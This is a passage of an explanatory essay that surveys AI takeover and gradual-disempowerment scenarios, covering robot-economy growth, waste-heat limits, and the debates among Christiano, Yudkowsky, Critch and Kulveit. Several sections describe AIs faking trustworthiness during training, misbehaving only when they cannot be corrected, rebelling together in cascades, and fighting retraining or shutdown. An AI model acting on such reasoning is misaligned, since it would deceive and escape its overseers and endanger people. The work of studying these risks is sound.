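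Chips could be an exception. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that the output of the most advanced chips might be very hard to double every year, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that extra capacity can make up for long lead times. The reader answered that this depends on whether money can speed up such an industry, and that the problem might appear only after several doublings. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't investigated it in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry in his tables. A robot economy can't do without chips, so if their output could double only every three years, the whole economy would eventually slow to that pace unless it found a way to use fewer of them.

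### Copper, oil and the last few tasks

Binder doesn't expect minerals to stop the growth. Iron, the main ingredient of machinery, is plentiful. Copper is harder to get, because people have already mined many of the richest deposits. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that in an economy ten times as large, mining a tonne of copper would take about 3.3 times as much capital as now. But mining is such a small part of the economy that this would hardly change the growth rate. Aluminium can also replace copper in most electrical equipment, although motors would be somewhat larger.

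Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that building a second economy the size of today's would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, out of about 1,500 billion recoverable barrels that remain. Coal would last far longer, but burning so much of it would be catastrophic for the climate. If solar panels with four hours of battery storage replaced fossil fuels, the economy would double in about 18 months, not counting construction delays or consumption. A commenter objected that a reliable supply needs far more storage, and Binder agreed, so the actual doubling time would be longer. His article puts it closer to two years than one.

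Better technology might remove this limit. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder describes solar panels built to last one year instead of twenty-five. They need so little material that the whole system, including storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, could produce the energy used to build it in about ten days. Including factories and delays, he estimates that the energy supply could double every ten days to a month. The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and on decades of engineering advances. The estimate also covers only energy, and he thinks robots and chips might limit growth more. The planet's limits on heat and available sunlight would also constrain growth.

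Some tasks may also resist automation. Binder replies that workers displaced from other tasks could do them. If one task in 20 still needs a human, and all workers move to such tasks, output can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. That is a little over four doublings, and he expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If one task in three needed a human, output could only triple. The argument also assumes that people can switch jobs easily. A dismissed lorry driver can probably learn to inspect solar panels, but training enough people to maintain the machines that print advanced chips may take years.

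Binder thinks regulation would slow the process without stopping it. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States gave them up, China could gain a far larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from getting the robots and the AI. Plan A relies on an agreement between the two governments holding. Binder is right that every country would have a reason to cheat, but an agreement between the main producers could work for longer than he suggests, because large factories are hard to hide and a country that can't make advanced chips needs a supplier.

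### Who would direct the machines?

Another reader of the series asked who would want all this output ("who is buying a car every other day?"). If machines only make what people buy, growth should slow once people have enough. Binder's partial answer is that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so consumer demand could support several doublings.

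After that, growth would continue only if somebody wanted more machines for another reason. A second reader replied that an arms race has no natural limit, and compared the factories to ones that a visitor builds on an alien planet, where growth doesn't depend on what the local creatures want to buy. A paperclip maximiser's factories wouldn't depend on consumer demand either.

Neither growth model's results depend on whether the machines are controlled by thousands of competing companies, one government or a misaligned AI. The models do show how quickly a lead could grow. If production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, and if it doubles every month, a two-month head start gives the same lead. Forethought adds that a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many possible routes to a takeover require new physical infrastructure.

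A small group could also start the process without converting the whole economy. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder considers investors who put a fixed share of national income into a separate, fully automated industry that reinvests everything it makes. The new industry matches the old economy in about five years if that share is 13 percent, and in about twelve if it is 0.1 percent, or roughly $30 billion a year in the United States. A large company could afford the smaller share, and so could an AI that had become rich by trading. But either would have to buy land, ore and electricity in plain view for years, from people who could refuse to sell.

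People would have the most power to refuse at the beginning. Binder thinks the early boom might bring more human workers into factories, and the first stage Forethought describes depends entirely on their labor.

Later on, the data centres would matter more than the workforce. In Binder's model, the AI that controls the robots runs in data centres rather than on the robots themselves. If people still controlled those data centres, they could stop millions of robots at once. But if an AI had already taken over the company that ran the data centres, as in Cotra's route, it would gain control of the robots without having to capture any factories.

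## Would people be left with anything?

An AI that directed the world's mines, factories and power stations could endanger people without disliking them. Farms and cities take up land that could hold solar panels and data centres, and people use energy and metals that could go to machines. Industry also gives off heat and pollution that harm people. Whether the AI would hold back depends on its goals, though how soon its activity would become dangerous depends mostly on physics.

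### Thirteen doublings

The world's energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Averaged over the year, that is about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts. The US Department of Energy (2016) puts the sunlight striking the earth at 173,000 TW, about 9,100 times as much. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to match that sunlight.

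Heat would become a problem well before then, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Sunlight averages about 340 watts per square metre over the whole planet, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Incoming Sunlight*. If machines used 1,730 TW, which is only six and a half doublings above present use, their waste heat would equal 1 percent of that sunlight, or 3.4 watts per square metre. This is close to the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which is 3.93 watts per square metre according to *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity Supplementary Material* (Smith, Nicholls and colleagues, 2021).

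Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate how much a planet warms for a given amount of waste heat. A warmer planet radiates more energy into space, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so it warms until it loses as much energy as it gains. If Q is the waste heat per square metre, S the strength of direct sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), A the share of sunlight that the planet reflects (0.3) and T its original temperature (288 kelvin, or 15°C), the warming ΔT is given by

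ΔT / T = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1.

The table applies this formula to several levels of energy use. Balbi and Lingam take the dangers in the last column from earlier research.

| Doublings above present energy use | Waste heat, watts per square metre | Warming | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01°C | Negligible |
| 6.5 | 3.4 | 1°C | Similar heating to doubled carbon dioxide |
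| 9 | 20 | 6°C | Worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 10 | 42 | 12°C | Large regions too hot for people |
| 12 | 172 | 42°C | The planet starts losing its water |

Balbi and Lingam think their formula underestimates the warming, because it leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would come with so much industry. The heat wouldn't necessarily make an AI stop, because twelve degrees of warming would bring the average temperature to 27°C, which most machines can easily tolerate.

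Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since the start of the industrial era. At that rate, ten doublings would take 350 years, but they would take ten to twenty if energy use doubled every year or two, as the models of a robot economy suggest it could.

Solar power would cause less warming than nuclear power or fossil fuels, because a panel adds only the heat from sunlight that the earth would otherwise have reflected. For a perfect panel, that heat equals 30 percent of the energy it supplies. But a panel that turns only a fifth of the light into electricity needs five times the area to supply the same power, so it adds five times as much heat.

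Panels also need land. Penn State's *Solar Energy Potential and Utilization* estimates that about 36,000 TW of usable sunlight reaches the land, and halves this to exclude forests, ice and other unsuitable places. Panels that convert a fifth of the remaining 18,000 TW would supply 3,600 TW, which is about seven and a half doublings above present use. Panels on that scale would cover the world's farmland, and an AI that didn't care about forests would have no reason to spare them.

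Moving industry into space would avoid much of this, since machines there can radiate their heat away from the earth. But the first factories and rockets would have to come from the earth, and an AI expanding quickly might do a great deal of damage before it left.

### Would an AI hire people?

An AI might do better by trading with people than by pushing them aside. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates the economic argument with a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Her accountant takes an hour and charges $300. Half an hour of the lawyer's time is worth $500, so she hires the accountant. The accountant is slower but gives up less by doing the work, which economists call a comparative advantage. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the same reasoning applies to human-level AIs because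 they face constraints too.

An AI, unlike a lawyer, can copy itself, so Salib and Goldstein expect it to be short of computer chips or energy rather than time. People's prospects depend on which is scarce. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. If chips are scarce, using one to steer a repair robot leaves fewer for finding primes, so the AI would do better to pay people to maintain its servers. People don't need advanced chips to live, so it could pay them generously in things it had plenty of, such as energy or vaccine formulas.

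The argument fails if energy is scarce. A human body runs on about 100 watts, or 2.4 kilowatt-hours a day. If a robot could do a person's daily work with half a kilowatt-hour, keeping the person alive to do it would use nearly five times as much energy. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and write that in that case an AI would have a strong incentive to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark".

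Even when people have a comparative advantage, they may not earn enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but there are now far fewer of them, and people keep them mainly for pleasure.

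Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance that wages will fall below what people need to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Technological progress could support wages for a while, but it will probably slow down, and investment can't create more land or energy. The article adds that people could still live well on other income. For example, someone who owns a field can live on the rent even if nobody wants to hire them. This only works if the AI respects their ownership.

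### Trading or taking

Salib and Goldstein argue that current law makes conflict more likely. Companies own their AIs and have good reason to switch off or retrain one whose goals they don't like, so that AI has little to lose by fighting.

In one model, people and the AI each get a payoff of 3,000 if they leave one another alone, and 1,000 if both attack. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if they had left one another alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

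They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely, or keep their activities private, because this could help them become too powerful. People and AIs could then make small deals, which courts would enforce. In the model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack would end the trading for good. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

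This calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but that is true only up to a point. Suppose each side values the next deal at a fraction δ of the present one. An endless series of deals is then worth

3 / (1 − δ),

which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the two sides trade every day, each can value next year's deals at about four-fifths of today's and still prefer peace. If they trade once a year, they have to care about the future almost as much as the present. A small chance that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience.

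Each side also has to trust the other. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 and the other payoffs stay the same, trading is better for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to trade too. Otherwise, attacking first is safer.

The payoff of 5,000 for a successful attack is also fixed, however long the winner survives. But an AI that defeated humanity could keep using the land and power stations it took. If it could produce more with those resources than it would gain by trading with their owners, then the more patient it was, the more willing it would be to attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of the European conquest of the Americas. To the Europeans, the labour of the people living there wasn't necessarily worth more than those people's land.

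Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today, and studies that link trade between countries with peace outnumber those that find the opposite by about two to one. But in these cases neither side could easily replace the other's workers with machines, so the evidence is more relevant to an AI that still needs people than to one with its own robot economy. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that people could arrange for valuable resources to be destroyed if an AI took over, which would make an attack less profitable.

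Like the bargains Shulman considered, their proposal gives much less protection against an AI that could easily win. It also works best if the AI is patient and short of a resource that people don't use, rather than eager for as much energy as possible.

### A gap in the sunlight

Some people hope that even a very powerful AI would leave the earth alone because there is so much energy elsewhere. The earth receives only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay that Yudkowsky wrote in 2024, rejects this argument. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

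Yudkowsky argues that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only a tiny share of the energy by leaving a gap for Earth, but would still need a reason to leave one. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, but Arnault won't send $77 to a stranger just because he can afford it. Offering the AI something in trade for the sunlight wouldn't necessarily help, because it might be able to get the same thing using less energy. Similarly, Arnault might enjoy a biscuit enough to pay $77 for it, but he won't pay that much if a shop sells the same biscuit for less.

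This argument works only if the AI always has a use for more energy. An AI with a bounded objective might need only a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky replies that AI companies wouldn't be satisfied with such an AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also expects training to produce an AI with many different goals, at least one of which would always benefit from a little more energy. If there are several AIs, one that wants all the sunlight is enough, unless the others can restrain it.

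People would probably be in trouble long before an AI enclosed the Sun. The heat from ten doublings of present energy use could make large regions unlivable, while going from all the sunlight that strikes the earth to all the light the Sun produces takes 31 doublings. Paul Christiano also considers climate damage from rapid industrialisation a more plausible danger than losing the Sun.

He was commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023), which gives two other reasons why an AI completely indifferent to people might kill them. It could use the energy in plants and animals, and people who had built one superintelligence might build a second that could compete with it. Soares thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever. Another commenter replied that several AI guards for every person would take little energy compared with keeping people alive.

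### How much concern is enough?

Christiano's main reply is that an AI probably wouldn't be completely indifferent to people, and that even slight concern could be enough for it to spare them. He estimates that killing everyone would increase the resources an AI could eventually use by between one part in a billion and one in a trillion. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from having to industrialise more carefully, which he guesses would delay the AI by about a month. That delay hardly matters to an AI that plans to spend billions of years settling other galaxies.

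A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. Humanity spends far more than that on protecting nature and on many other things most people care about only a little. Christiano thinks an AI could easily come to care that much about the civilisation that built it.

Yudkowsky agrees that sparing people would take few of an AI's resources. He calculates that everyone's bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, which is five millionths of the sunlight reaching the earth. But he argues that an AI with no desire to keep people alive wouldn't give up even that much. So he and Christiano mainly disagree about whether an AI would care about people at all. Yudkowsky expects AIs to have many goals, which could support either side, since an AI with more goals is more likely to have one that concerns people.

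But even a tiny share of an AI's resources could be a lot. If it could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth would be a whole galaxy. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would give one up to spare people only if it preferred their survival to a galaxy full of paperclips, which is a fairly strong preference. A much weaker preference would be enough if each extra galaxy mattered less to the AI than the one before. For an AI that valued every doubling of its resources equally, losing one galaxy out of a billion would matter only about a billionth as much as losing half of them.

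Soares thinks it is moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because the AI might prefer an improved imitation to the people who already exist. He compares such an AI to people who want to preserve nature but would redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffered.

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates the odds of these possibilities, while warning that the subject is very speculative. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. It might care about them, or it might expect aliens who care about them to reward it for keeping them alive. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough. The AI might be so impatient that it saw a month's delay as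 a serious loss, or be racing against other AIs, or never get around to something it cared about so little. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 percent chance that the AI would have this motivation and that it would protect people from the AI's industrial expansion.

Even if an AI cared a little about people, that would do much less to protect them during the takeover itself. An AI that wasn't sure of winning might kill a great many people to improve its chances, even if it would rather have kept them alive. Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. One reader thought the chance that an AI would care even a little was only 10 to 15 percent, which would make extinction much more likely.

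Survival could also mean very different things. Greenblatt thinks that preserving the earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, but that the AI could use even less by putting people in shelters and letting the oceans boil. Scanning their brains and running them as computer programs would take less still, perhaps a trillionth. An AI that cared only slightly about human survival might choose the shelters or the brain scans, even if people would much rather keep the earth.

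## Could people lose control without any AI seizing it?

Several researchers describe futures in which people lose control of the economy and the state without any AI seizing either. In some of these futures, nearly every machine still does the job its owners gave it. In a takeover, by contrast, people's fate depends on the winning AI's goals.

### Christiano's two stories

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described two ways a catastrophe could happen. He wrote that it would probably not come from one malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

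The first starts with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A political campaign can test a thousand messages and keep the ones that get Bob to vote for Alice. Trial and error can't help Bob work out whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the answer. Similarly, a reduction in reported crime is easier to measure than success in preventing crime. AI makes it much easier to reach measurable goals, so they increasingly crowd out the things people actually care about.

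A police force that uses AI to bring down reported crime might at first prevent crimes, then find that hiding its failures and discouraging complaints lowers the figures with less effort. People would notice some of this and choose better measures or ban the worst tricks. But as society became more complicated, they would need AI to design these fixes too, and they would have to judge that AI by measurable results as well. Christiano expected no clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

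Christiano's second story is about systems that want influence. Training tests many ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would try to score well, because good work would earn it more responsibility. Testing for trustworthiness might then favour the systems best at appearing trustworthy. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems, though he thought it very plausible that it would by default. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it is clever enough to gain anything by faking them.

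For years these systems would do useful work, with an occasional scandal, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. The danger comes when society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures. People could also lose control quietly. For example, military leaders might give an order one day and find that nothing happens.

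### Why many systems might fail together

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) explained how ordinary business decisions could make a takeover possible. He imagined a world in which AIs run factories and investment firms, write most code and would fight any war. People can't follow the details, so they judge the AIs by results and rely on other AIs to catch bad behaviour. Christiano expects this in good futures as well as bad ones, but by then people are safe only if the AIs don't turn against them together.

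A single AI that misbehaved would achieve little, because the others would stop it or report it. Christiano compares the situation to a human revolt, which can settle into either general obedience or general rebellion. Rebelling is pointless for an AI that expects the rest to obey, but nothing deters it from joining if it expects them to rebel.

Small differences can decide which of these happens. Suppose each of 100 systems joins a revolt after seeing a certain number of others do so. One will start alone, one will join after seeing one rebel, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up in revolt. But if the second system waits to see two rebels instead of one, the first rebels alone and none of the rest follow. The two groups are almost identical, so testing a typical member wouldn't show which group people were dealing with.

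The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looked a little like such a cascade, but nearly all the agents that joined it were copies of one model. A world that ran on many different models would be less likely to fail all at once.

Developers could also make the problem worse while trying to fix it. If they penalise every small misdeed they catch, a system may learn to behave well, or it may learn to misbehave only when nobody can correct it afterwards. Christiano said it was unclear which of these a system would learn. He put the chance of outcomes like these in the tens of percent, and expected clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem was real.

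Even people who saw the danger might be unable to reverse course. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI, and the AIs wouldn't want people to undo the change.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put more weight on competition between companies. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software soon does most of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind.

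The most automated companies make deals faster than anyone else, so they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form what Critch calls a production web, a network of companies that can keep running without outside supplies or labour. Within a few years, most have replaced their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

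Each company roughly aims to produce as much as possible in its own industry. People get cheap goods, so they find it hard to show in court that the companies have harmed them. The companies settle their accounts in digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies' facilities, which are too well defended to shut down. Industry then gradually uses up or destroys the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

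Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up, and the ending is the same each time. In the bank version, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Critch calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", meaning that it continues even if different people or machines carry out the steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away.

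If Critch is right, fixing or shutting down one company's AI won't be enough, because a competitor will take its place. Governments would also have to reduce the competitive pressure. But his story still depends partly on misalignment. The companies' real objectives are whatever their software learned in training, and Critch says only that those objectives once led to productive business practices.

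### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have stayed reasonably good for people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and these systems have never been able to run without people. A government that let its workers starve, for example, would soon be short of taxes and soldiers. AI could remove the need for people, and the paper argues that their deliberate control would weaken along with it.

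In the economy, people would lose their wages, and then their part in business decisions, as AIs became better at both the work and the decisions. Companies would have less reason to make what people want if most of their customers were other automated companies.

A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and enforce its laws. If AI did the work and AI companies paid the taxes, a government could be very efficient and have little reason to listen to its citizens. Politicians might still pass laws, but AIs would draft them and advise on which to pass.

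Culture has had a safeguard against harmful ideas. Ideas spread through people, so a group whose beliefs made its members unproductive or killed them tended to lose out to other groups. AIs could create and spread such ideas without suffering the consequences, and they could also learn to exploit people's psychological weaknesses.

Each loss makes the others more likely. People with less money have less influence over politicians and the media. A government that depends on AI companies for revenue has a reason to favour them over its voters. If people come to regard human judgement as slow and unreliable, they will hand over more decisions to AI at work and in government. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, discussed the argument in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, who describes in his introduction people losing control "even if every AI does exactly what it's told".

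In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches a similar conclusion about the state, but he expects people to lose power to other people. He argues that Western governments built welfare states because they feared socialist revolution. Throughout history, the rich and powerful have depended on everyone else for labour and military strength. With capable AI and robots, they would no longer depend on others and would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education.

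A simple bargaining model, with invented numbers, shows how this works. Suppose a ruling group controls all of a country's income, and the public demands a share s of it. If the rulers refuse, people stop working, which destroys a share h of the income, and they revolt, with a probability p of taking everything that remains. Selfish rulers will agree to the demand only if

s < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − h).

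If a strike would destroy half the income and a revolt would have a 20 percent chance of succeeding, the rulers will give up as much as 60 percent of the income to avoid both. Suppose robots then take over most jobs and much of the policing, so that a strike would destroy only 2 percent of the income and a revolt would have a 5 percent chance of succeeding. The rulers will now give up at most 6.9 percent.

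People could still be better off if the economy grew enough, since 6.9 percent of an economy nine times as large is slightly more than 60 percent of the original. The model also leaves out any concern rulers may have for their fellow citizens. But Carvalho doubts this growth would happen. He worries that people competing with AI would stop investing in their own skills, and that output could shrink dramatically as machines replaced them. In his worst case, the elite let most people die because robots provide the same services using less energy.

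Carvalho presents this as unlikely but catastrophic. It would be less likely if advanced AI turned out to be cheap, because a few companies would then find it harder to dominate the economy. He recommends stronger competition policy, choosing some legislators by lot, and building advanced AI in more countries.

### Which of the six claims do these accounts need?

These accounts don't need an AI that escapes or steals, but they keep much of the rest of the runaway scenario.

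| Claim in the runaway scenario | Christiano's first story | Christiano's second story | Production web | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective rewards having more | Systems pursue measurable targets, such as profit | Some systems seek influence | Companies try to produce as much as possible | Competition rewards growth, whatever each AI wants |
| The system takes more than its operators granted | Not needed | Only once people can't recover control | Not needed | Not needed |
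| It outgrows those who could stop it | Many systems do so together | Many systems do so together | The network of companies does | Institutions that run on AI do |
| It controls markets and infrastructure | People delegate control | People delegate control | People delegate control | People delegate control |
| It directs physical production | In the background | In the background | Essential | Needed to replace manual workers |
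| It uses the planet for its goal | Not needed | Possible, but not described | Industry destroys what people need to live | Possible, but not needed |

People hand over most of the control themselves, as in *AI 2027*, so better security would do very little to prevent the loss. It can happen without any single AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage and without AI improving explosively. There may also be no particular system to switch off. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore puts much of the protection at a later stage, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their basic needs.

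But these accounts make assumptions that the runaway scenario doesn't need. Competition has to be so strong that anyone who keeps people in charge falls behind, and governments have to fail to restrain it. Kulveit and colleagues also assume that institutions will treat people much worse once they no longer need them. Christiano's second story requires many systems to fail in the same direction. Because the slower versions could take years or decades, people would have far more chances to intervene than they would against Bostrom's seed AI.

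### Could owners, voters and AI advisers correct the drift?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought, makes the most detailed case that people could keep control. Davidson argues that even if nobody earned a wage, people would still own the companies and the machines. They could have AIs invest for them and could tax whatever the AIs earned. Since they would have the money, they would also decide which cultural products sold.

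Davidson expected a small number of people to end up with most of the wealth and power, which is close to Carvalho's fear. But he couldn't see how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would lose control if their AIs were truly aligned. Honest AI advisers would warn them of what was coming, and a group that small should be able to agree on a response. Meanwhile, millions of AIs doing research at high speed could correct any remaining misalignment. He thought that a few people seizing extreme power, or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe, was about ten times as likely as everyone losing power to well-aligned AI.

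In the comments, Kulveit replied that owning shares protects people only while the state enforces property rights. That is already true, but today someone who loses their savings can usually go back to work. He also questioned whether people who kept formal authority would keep actual control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Similarly, a government's AIs might serve the government as an institution and leave its leaders to approve whatever the AIs decide.

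Another commenter pointed out that British kings didn't drift into irrelevance. Parliament's supporters beheaded one and overthrew another, and later kings had good reason to give way peacefully. On this reading, the history is poor evidence that rulers lose power without noticing, though it still supports Kulveit's narrower point that a title can outlast the power that went with it.

Kulveit's argument about culture is harder to answer. Davidson treats people's preferences as a check on what AIs produce, but culture also shapes those preferences. Kulveit's example is Elon Musk, whose opinions seem to be influenced by anonymous social media accounts run by people with a tiny fraction of his wealth. Davidson replied that people would own the AIs that produce culture. That would help if the owners wanted to inform their audience, but many media companies already make money from clickbait.

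Good advice may also fail to keep people in control. One of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting their AIs take over afterwards. Each leader who took such a deal would pressure rivals to do the same. Davidson made a similar argument against his own view, in which people choose AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, while rival countries fail to reach an agreement because neither will let the other's AI inspect its own. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still thought such a large change unlikely.

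A personal AI adviser for every citizen would help ordinary people as well as leaders. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a post by another of the paper's authors, supports the idea but points out that companies and governments would have AIs too. Someone who sues a large company today faces human lawyers and can sometimes outsmart them. Someone relying on a cheap AI would probably lose to the company's best one. A company's AIs could also share a plan, while millions of personal AIs would work for people who want different things. The post concludes that people would still need a state committed to protecting their power. One reader proposed that the government give everyone an equally powerful AI and have these AIs debate in a parliament, but this also depends on such a state.

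Another reader asked why companies would do things that are catastrophic for their shareholders. A company that served its shareholders could automate as fully and trade as fast as its rivals. One possible answer is that companies that spend nothing on people grow faster. Suppose two companies of equal size both earn 30 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a third of its profit to shareholders and so grows by 20 percent. After 50 years, the company that pays shareholders has less than 2 percent of their combined wealth.

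The company that pays dividends has also grown to about 9,100 times its original size. Its shareholders have lost nearly all their relative influence, but they are extremely rich. They are in danger only if the other company can outbid them for something they can't live without, such as farmland, or can ignore the laws that protect them. They could also keep up by postponing their dividends. Competition is a much better explanation of why people's share of the world might shrink than of why they would starve.

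So far there is very little direct evidence about whether people would resist the drift. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing a society in which each change reinforces the next and the slide towards disaster meets no serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people respond to what they believe is coming as well as to what has already happened, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank. Fear of losing control could therefore produce mass movements and new laws long before AI was able to run the economy.

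His historical examples show that societies can change the course of a technology, but not that they would do so in time. In both Christiano's and Critch's stories, people resist but fail, because reformers don't know what to change or because countries that slow down fall behind. Jedlička doesn't expect the resistance to be peaceful. He thinks the approach of very powerful AI could by itself cause a major social conflict, which is one of the shocks that Christiano thought could make many AI systems fail together.

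## What if AI's influence stays bounded?

Jedlička expects people to resist before AI can run the economy. Other writers doubt that AI will get that far any time soon, even if nobody resists. They expect it to have large effects, perhaps as large as electricity's, while people go on deciding where to use it and what it may access. Their reasons differ, so they dispute different claims in the chain of six.

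### Decades, as with electricity

The fullest case for bounded influence is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal because they expect its largest effects to take decades to arrive, and think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

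Once researchers invent a method, developers have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, on the World Bank's website, Narayanan gives each stage, including invention, its own measure of progress and its own obstacles.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
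| New methods | Large language models | Standard tests, called benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of whether people work better with it | Unreliability, and fitting a general method to a particular job |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs |

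A breakthrough at the first stage can bring little progress at the later ones. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software can handle harder roads and so collects better data. But their progress took more than two decades, because the cars had to be safe while they learned.

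Hospitals had a related problem with a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases on the wards. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time the prediction was no use.

Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the gains still barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners benefited only when they rearranged whole buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently.

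Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that capability gives AI power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, only if people let it. They apply this to the paperclip maximiser. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it, so a system that took orders so literally would never get as far as running a factory.

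This blocks the third and fourth claims, because the agent fails early tests while people can still stop it, and nobody then gives it markets or infrastructure to run. Ordinary computer security is meant to block the second claim by giving each program only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to supervise AI through audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs, like the ones stock exchanges adopted after a sudden crash in 2010, and they expect this kind of supervision to become a growing share of human work. They don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would soon be approving them without checking.

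They also doubt that AI will far outperform people, because people can use AI too. They think few real tasks are like chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

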